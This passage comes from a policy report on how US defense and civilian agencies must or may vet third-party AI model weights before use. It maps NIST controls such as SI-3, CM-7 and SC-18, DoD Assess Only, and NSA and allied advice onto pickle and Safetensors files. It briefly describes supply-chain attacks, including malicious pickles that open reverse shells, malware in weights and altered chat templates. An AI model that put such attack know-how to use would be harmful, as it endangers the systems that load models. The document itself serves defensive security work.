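The guide's main text is more useful on scanning than its tables are. It recommends vulnerability scans and secure code scans whenever someone adds a new model to a system, though these look mainly for accidental weaknesses rather than malware. The department also tells programs to use the AI scanning tools in its catalogue and warns that these do not replace the ordinary scanners on the infrastructure. It does not require either kind of tool to be able to read pickle files.

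DoD also recommends code review under SA-11(1). This is hard to apply to a model from a public hub, because NIST writes the SA-11 enhancements as requirements that an agency places on the developer. An agency has no contract with someone who uploaded a free model, so its own staff would have to do the review.

### NIST's unfinished overlay

For a workshop on 14 January, NIST (2026) outlined an overlay for systems that use predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. The outline is the most detailed text so far in NIST's planned series of AI overlays. It contains 11 worked entries and a list of 48 more controls that NIST might include. SI-3 is on the list, without any explanation of how to apply it to a model.

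The only worked entry from the SI-3 family is SI-3(8), an enhancement for detecting unauthorized commands. NIST's explanation covers commands that an attacker submits to a model as input. NIST recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as websites check for text that would tamper with a database. The explanation does not discuss commands already inside a model file when the agency downloads it.

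The wording of SI-3(8) itself would suit model files better than this explanation does. The enhancement requires an organization to detect chosen operating-system commands at the kernel, the core of the operating system, and to warn of, record or block them. A malicious pickle that opens a reverse shell has to make requests to the kernel, whatever opcodes it contains. The research tool ModelTracer detects attacks in a similar way. An agency could therefore use SI-3(8) to monitor the machine where it first loads a model, although no NIST baseline includes the enhancement.

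Two other parts of the outline are more relevant to model files. NIST advises organizations, in the entry for vulnerability scanning, to adapt their tools to the components that AI systems add, including "different model artifacts", and to scan after significant changes to a model. NIST also lists SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, as a possible addition. If a model file counts as an input to the software that loads it, an agency could use SI-10(5) to require the Safetensors format.

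The outline includes neither CM-7 nor SC-18, so NIST has offered no advice on how to adapt either control to models. Their absence does not mean that NIST considers them irrelevant, because the outline assumes that an organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, which contains both SC-18 and CM-7(5).

The overlay is also far from final. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page lists no draft after the January outline. NIST last updated the page in October 2026, when it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS but announced no new controls. Even if the overlay were finished, it would be up to organizations to apply its controls as needed.

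### MITRE's SAFE-AI

MITRE's SAFE-AI framework, published in April 2025, links threats against AI systems to 100 controls from NIST's catalogue. It divides a system into its environment, platform, models and data. The framework carries a notice that it does not represent an official government position, but it can still influence assessments because it includes sample interview questions for assessors.

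One of its threats is "insecure deserialization", the general name for the weakness that makes pickle dangerous. Kressel and colleagues match this threat to SI-10, which requires organizations to check that inputs are valid, and to SC-5, which concerns attacks that overload a system, but not to SI-3. Their description of the threat has little advice on pickle. It is mostly about malicious prompts to language models, with a brief warning that attackers might alter a model's rules so that they run malicious code.

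SI-3 appears under a separate threat, the insertion of backdoors and malware, where it applies to all four parts of the system. Its sample questions are the clearest advice in any of the three documents. One is about how an organization scans "the entire model", and how it scans files and code before they become part of the model. The sample answer has a blank where the organization must state whether its tools can scan all file types or only some, so an honest answer would show whether they can read pickle files.

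SAFE-AI includes the main CM-7 control but not the allow-listing enhancement, and its sample CM-7 question for models concerns who can access the computers that hold the models. It applies SC-18, the mobile code control, to the platform and not to models. MITRE and DoD therefore disagree about which part of an AI system SC-18 covers.

| Control | DoD, models in development | DoD, models in deployment | NIST outline | SAFE-AI, models |
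|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-3 | Not listed | Listed | Proposed, without explanation | Listed |
| CM-7(5) | Listed | Listed | Assumed from the baseline | Not listed |
| CM-7(7) and CM-7(8) | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| SC-18 | Listed | Listed | Assumed from the baseline | Listed for the platform only |
| SC-18(4) | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| SI-10, input validation | Not listed | Listed | Proposed | Listed |

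In the two government documents, DoD associates SI-3, allow-listing and mobile code rules with AI models, and NIST proposes SI-3 for an overlay. Neither document states that SI-3 requires a scanner that can read model files or that an allow-list must include models, and neither mentions pickle. An agency that adopts a strict reading can cite these documents in support, but cannot claim that they require that reading.

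### Evidence an assessor could accept

Assessors use a companion publication, SP 800-53A, which NIST (2025) updated alongside release 5.2.0. They examine documents, interview staff and test the system. For model files, an organization's existing evidence may be much weaker than it looks.

| Control | Evidence that proves little | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SI-3 | A log showing that antivirus software scanned the download | A clean result from a scanner that can read the format, and a successful test with a harmless sample |
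| CM-7(5) | An approved list that includes Python | A list that also covers packages and model files, and a test in which the system refuses an unlisted model |
| SC-18 | A policy on browser scripts | A policy that names pickle, accompanying Python files and chat templates, with settings that enforce it |

SI-3(6), a catalogue enhancement that no NIST baseline includes, has organizations put known harmless code into a system and confirm that their protection detects and reports it. An assessor could use a pickle that only prints a message, like the one Hugging Face's engineers made. Saving the pickle inside a normal PyTorch archive would be best, because some scanners fail on the packaging rather than the opcodes.

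Some tools, such as ModelShield, ignore harmless samples by design, so a missed sample does not always mean a tool has failed. Detecting the sample is also only weak evidence that a tool would catch new attacks. The test is most useful for identifying software that cannot read pickle at all.

An assessor should also find out what happens when a scan fails. If the organization lets staff load files that its scanner could not read, a clean record may only mean that the scanner skipped them. The fourth part of SI-3 requires staff to address false alarms, which are especially common with pickle, so the assessor should also ask how staff handle them.

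An assessor needs less evidence for Safetensors files. The official loader checks a file's structure each time it loads one, so a record of the format and the loader's version, together with the ordinary antivirus log, should satisfy SI-3 for the weights. The assessor would still need to see how the organization handles the configuration files, templates and Python code that came with the weights.

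Two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same system, because much depends on how the organization has defined the details that SI-3 leaves open. If its security plan does not mention model files, an assessor who objects to using antivirus software alone can cite only the general wording of SI-3. If the plan requires staff to scan every pickle with a named tool and load it with a restricted loader, the assessor can check whether they did.

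## What US federal programs must do before importing third-party weights

A US defense program must put outside weights through a security assessment called Assess Only before using them, and the system that hosts them must have an authorization to operate (ATO). Most more specific measures, such as using a scanner built for AI models, inspecting a model on an isolated machine or choosing a safe file format, are only recommended. Civilian agencies must meet NIST's baselines and keep an inventory of their software, but since January 2026 the White House has left most other software security decisions to the agencies.

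### The instruction behind the defense process

The main binding document for defense is DoD Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems*, which took effect on 19 July 2022 (DoD, 2022). It applies to every part of the department and every kind of system, including weapons and computers with no network connection. Before a system begins operating, a government employee called the authorizing official must review its security risk and approve the system. The official can delegate the preparation but not the decision, and can withdraw the approval at any time.

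Technologies "below the system level", such as software and hardware components, do not need their own ATO, but they must complete the Assess Only process. A program can therefore add an assessed component to an authorized server without repeating the whole authorization.

The instruction does not mention AI, but DoD applied this rule to models in its July 2025 tailoring guide, which classifies a model as a technology below the system level. Even if a guide cannot create a duty, a program would gain little from rejecting that classification, because the instruction applies cybersecurity requirements to all of the department's programs, systems and technologies. A model that was not below the system level would presumably be a system and need an ATO.

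Another provision requires programs to rate a system's risk by the most severe threat to any of its components. A small image classifier stored in a pickle file could therefore raise the risk rating of an otherwise well-protected server.

CSIAC, one of the department's information centers, still listed the instruction in its *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a map of the department's security rules. Its *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* records no replacement up to 3 August 2026.

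In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The instruction still appears to apply, because DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page diagram, matches each phase to steps in the existing framework. For example, the Test phase corresponds to assessing controls and the Onboard phase to authorizing the system. A program that follows the new construct should therefore still expect to assess a model and obtain an ATO for its host.

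### How Assess Only works for a model

DoD's guide directs programs to a form of Assess Only called Assess and Incorporate. The team first identifies the security requirements that apply to the model and adapts them to the model's intended use. It then assesses the model against them, which can include checking that nobody has altered the files and reviewing any code.

If scans of the host or its applications find a serious weakness, staff fix it and test the model again, since the fix might affect how the model runs. If they cannot fix it before deployment, the authorizing official can refuse to authorize the system, or accept the risk and record the reasons in a plan of action and milestones, the system's formal list of known weaknesses and planned fixes.

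The team then adds its evidence about the model to the host system's authorization package. DoD asks for the model's source, its training background, and the results of scans and cybersecurity tests. This applies whether the host is an office server, a cloud service or a weapon. A small device in the field may have no authorization package because the device itself went through Assess Only. In that case, the model's evidence goes into the package that contains the device's assessment.

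Adding a model to an authorized system does not usually require a new authorization to operate (ATO). The authorizing official decides whether one is needed, and DoD advises getting one if the model changes the system's risk.

Of the four kinds of evidence, the source is probably the most useful against malicious files, because the known attackers uploaded new repositories instead of altering a trusted publisher's model. The training background shows where the weights came from but not what code is in the file. The scan results are useful only if the scanner can read the file's format. The guide does not mention pickle, Safetensors or any other model file format, so a package could contain everything DoD asks for without stating which format the program imported.

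DoD acknowledges in the guide that no single set of criteria is enough for every model. It tells teams to agree with the authorizing official on what each check must show before a model moves to the next stage. That is a good time to settle which formats and scanners the official will accept.

The detailed instructions for Assess and Incorporate are on the DoD Cybersecurity Knowledge Service, a website open only to people with a department access card or an approved certificate, so the public cannot check whether the instructions include a rule on file formats. Such a rule would carry more weight than the tailoring guide, because under Instruction 8510.01 the heads of DoD components must require the use of the site's implementation guidance and assessment procedures.

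### Separating duties from advice in the guide

DoD describes the guide as "tailoring guidance and best practices", but it contains many sentences with "must" or "need to". Some of these repeat duties from Instruction 8510.01, which would apply even if DoD withdrew the guide:

- The host system must have a valid ATO before it operates.
- The model must complete Assess Only.
- The program must select controls under CNSSI 1253 and implement them.
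- The program must keep a plan for fixing known weaknesses.
- The program must review and test the system's security at least once a year.

The list of evidence about the model comes from the guide. The instruction requires only four general documents in an authorization package: a security plan, an assessment report, any plans of action and the authorization decision. The guide also recommends scanning whenever someone adds a model, using DoD's catalogue of AI scanning tools and storing models in a secure repository.

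Controls can make some of this advice mandatory. SI-3, for example, requires a program to scan a downloaded model, although ordinary antivirus software can satisfy the control. An authorizing official can go further by approving a security plan that requires Safetensors or names a particular scanner, and the system's owner must then follow that plan. The official's expectations may therefore matter more to a program manager than whether the guide uses "should" or "must."

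DoD did not apply the guide retroactively to systems already in operation. It asks organizations to use the guide when they upgrade those systems, where feasible, and during their annual control reviews. A model that a program imported years ago might therefore get its first close inspection at the next annual review.

### A withdrawn memorandum and newer defense rules

DoD also asks for a software bill of materials, a list of the software's components, as part of a model's evidence. The guide cites memorandum M-22-18 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). But *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded that memorandum and its companion, M-23-16, on 23 January 2026. Vought, OMB's director, wrote that M-22-18 had imposed burdensome accounting and put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

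The new memorandum, M-26-05, makes the bill of materials optional. Agencies may write contracts that require a software producer to supply one on request. The White House's list of memoranda, which has entries from April 2026, still included M-26-05.

The change makes little difference to the danger from model files. A bill of materials might show that a model depends on an unfamiliar Python package, but it would not normally show what a pickle stream does when loaded. DoD can still ask programs for a bill of materials as good practice, but it should not cite M-22-18 as the reason.

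A newer defense instruction, on "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. That record would include a coding model that a team runs from downloaded weights, but would include a model that sorts satellite images only if the team also used it to produce or test software.

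The same instruction also requires the responsible part of the department, before deploying any AI-enabled capability, to determine the risks of the particular use and verify that it has done enough to reduce them. Harper mentions no rule on model file formats or scanners. The instruction requires developers to review AI-generated code as unverified input, but this applies to code a model writes, not code inside the model's own files.

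The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 also requires the department to write a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. CSIAC's changelog lists no such policy up to 3 August 2026, but it also omits the AI tailoring guide, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. A program should ask its component's chief information security officer about newer policy before relying on the 2025 guide.

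### Inspecting a model before it reaches the main network

The clearest official advice on what to do with a newly downloaded model is NSA (2024), which the US National Security Agency published on 16 April 2024 with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organizations that run other developers' AI on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially those with valuable systems that face capable attackers. Many military programs fit that description.

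The agencies advise organizations to inspect a new model in a "secure development zone" before running it in their main network, training it further or deploying it. They also advise scanning it for malicious code with AI-specific scanners that the organization has approved, "if and when available". Once the model is in use, they recommend scanning continuously for tampering and fully evaluating every new version.

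The advice does not define "secure development zone." An organization could take the term to mean a separate network that still has internet access, but the isolated conversion machine described earlier would be a safer place to open an unknown file.

NSA and its partners also state that "models are software" and may contain malicious code. This supports the view that federal software rules apply to weights, and it has some authority because CISA and the FBI co-authored the document. However, the document is advisory, so it does not change the definition of software in any NIST control.

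The agencies mention safetensors only once, as an example of files that an organization could encrypt. They do not recommend the format over pickle or explain why the choice matters.

### The allied advice on file formats

Later guidance covers file formats more directly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* on 16 October 2025. The agency revised and expanded it with partner agencies in March 2026, according to its summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). NSA is the only US partner, and the others are from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

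The guidance covers malicious code in packaged models and in accompanying components such as installation scripts. It also covers malware hidden in weights or metadata, which ordinary antivirus software may not scan.

The agencies recommend formats that store weights without executable content, or that store a model's structure in a form that cannot be changed. They also recommend loading options that accept only weights. Safetensors and PyTorch's weights-only setting fit these descriptions, although the guidance names neither Safetensors nor pickle. A program could cite the guidance to support a Safetensors rule, but would have to explain the connection.

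The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say these methods rarely have significant downsides and recommend that organizations use them where possible. This is reasonable for most language models but too optimistic for some others, such as the object-detection models that PyTorch's restricted loader blocks.

The guidance is more cautious about scanners. It suggests considering tools that look for malicious content, but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify and that users should assess them first. The controlled tests described earlier support that warning.

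The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of model versions that the organization has tested and approved. They suggest using checksums and digital signatures to confirm that files have not changed since publication, but note that these cannot reveal changes made before publication.

Under the guidance, organizations should quarantine outside training data on isolated systems before testing it, but the section on models leaves out this useful step. The 2024 advice includes it for models through a secure development zone, so programs would benefit from using the two documents together.

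Neither document binds US agencies. The partner agencies let organizations choose measures based on their own risk assessments. Under Instruction 8510.01, NSA assesses risks and recommends ways to strengthen defense systems, but the authorizing official decides whether a system may operate.

### What civilian agencies must do

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires civilian agencies to protect their systems, including those that contractors run for them, and to follow NIST's security standards. Those standards make the low, moderate and high baselines mandatory for systems outside national security, although agencies can tailor the baselines. Even a low-impact system must therefore meet SI-3.

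All three baselines also include CM-4, which requires an agency to analyze the security impact of a change before making it. CM-4 is the nearest civilian equivalent to Assess Only. An agency must therefore consider how outside weights could affect the security of an authorized system before adding them, but CM-4 does not specify how to inspect a model file.

M-26-05 applies to both civilian and defense agencies. It makes each agency head responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of both and develop policies for checking them that fit their own risks and needs.

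The memorandum doesn't mention AI, so an agency has to decide whether a model belongs in the software inventory. The agency should include models because NSA, CISA and the FBI call them software. The inventory would also help it quickly find which of its systems had a copy of a model if, for example, Hugging Face removed that model for containing malware.

Many agencies run AI on commercial cloud services, which the government authorizes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A FedRAMP authorization covers the provider's service, not files that customers upload to it. The provider handles the weights for models it hosts as part of an authorized service, but an agency that rents a server and loads a model from Hugging Face has to check the model.

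Defense programs divide responsibility the same way. DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorization for cloud services that handle public information and requires extra controls for non-public information. In either case, DoD's guide tells the program to assess the model separately and add the results to the authorization package.

| Document | Date | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Instruction 8510.01 | 19 July 2022 | No replacement recorded by 3 August 2026 | Binding on defense |
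| DoD AI tailoring guide, version 2 | 14 July 2025 | Cites a memorandum that OMB has since withdrawn | Advice, with some binding duties from other documents |
| Instruction on Accelerated Mission Software | Signed 31 August 2026 | In force since 8 September 2026 | Binding on defense |
| OMB M-22-18 | 2022 | Rescinded on 23 January 2026 | None |
| OMB M-26-05 | 23 January 2026 | In force | Binding on civilian and defense agencies |
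| NSA and allied deployment advice | 16 April 2024 | No later revision | Advice |
| Australian Signals Directorate and allied supply-chain guidance | 16 October 2025 | Revised in March 2026 | Advice |

### One import from request to authorization package

Suppose a military maintenance office has a server with a current authorization to operate (ATO) and wants a language model to summarize repair reports. It chooses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The repository contains Safetensors files, an older pickle copy of the same weights, a configuration file, a chat template and one Python file. The table shows how the office could import the model carefully, including steps that none of the documents requires.

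| Step | What happens | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The office confirms that the server has a current ATO | DoD instruction | Binding |
| 2 | It records the publisher, repository and exact version | DoD guide, for the source | Advice |
| 3 | It inspects the model in a secure development zone | NSA | Advice |
| 4 | It selects the Safetensors files | Australian Signals Directorate | Advice |
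| 5 | It deletes the pickle copy | None | Not required |
| 6 | It reviews the Python file as code, or removes it | DoD guide, for code review | Advice |
| 7 | It compares the chat template with the original developer's version | None | Not required |
| 8 | It scans every file with antivirus software | SI-3, through the DoD instruction | Binding |
| 9 | It scans the model with an AI-specific scanner | NSA and the DoD guide | Advice |
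| 10 | It installs security updates for the loading software | SI-2, the control for fixing flaws, through the DoD instruction | Binding |
| 11 | It first loads the model with the network blocked and `trust_remote_code` off | None | Not required |
| 12 | It tests the model's accuracy and security | DoD guide and NSA | Advice |
| 13 | It completes Assess Only | DoD instruction | Binding |
| 14 | It records a hash of every file and registers the approved version | NSA and Australian Signals Directorate | Advice |
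| 15 | It adds the model's source, training background, scan results and test results to the server's package | DoD guide | Advice |
| 16 | The authorizing official decides whether the server needs a new authorization | DoD instruction and DoD guide | Binding |

Five of the 16 steps are binding, eight follow official advice, and three have no source in these documents. The test in step 12 could also be binding for some programs, because DoD has a separate instruction on testing and evaluation.

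The three steps without a source are cheap, and each guards against a kind of attack described earlier.

Step 2 requires an office to judge the publisher. DoD, citing other department instructions, tells organizations to hold their suppliers to the same security standards as themselves. An office cannot enforce this against an unknown publisher on Hugging Face, but it can choose the original developer's repository over a copy, confirm through the developer's own website that the account is genuine, and record that it did both.

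The office can remove the Python file if the model loads without it. Otherwise, the reviewer should approve that exact version of the file, and the office should keep its own copy.

The authorization package needs no special document for the model. In the server's security plan, the office can describe its rules for models, such as accepting only Safetensors and storing approved files in a protected folder. The scan results, test results and hashes can go in the assessment report. If the scanner cannot examine chat templates, the office can list that weakness in the plan of action and explain that staff compare templates by hand. The authorizing official's decision completes the package.

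Training background can be hard to supply because many publishers say little about their data. The office should record what the publisher has disclosed and what is missing, so that the official knowingly accepts the gap.

The binding rules require little when a model is available only as a pickle file. The office could complete Assess Only with an ordinary antivirus scan and load the pickle on the server if the authorizing official accepted the risk. None of the documents requires the office to convert the file first or use a restricted loader, but a cautious official could make conversion on an isolated machine a condition of approval.

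The office should repeat the inspection when the publisher releases a new version. Approving a repository by name gives little protection, because the publisher can change the files later, as Mir2k did. The office could compare hashes to find which files had changed and concentrate on those.

If another military office later wants the same model, DoD encourages it to reuse the first office's security evidence instead of repeating the tests, a practice DoD calls reciprocity. The second office can use the hashes to confirm that it has identical files, but its own authorizing official still has to decide whether the evidence suits the new use. A scan that was adequate for a server with no internet access may not be enough for an AI agent that can run commands.
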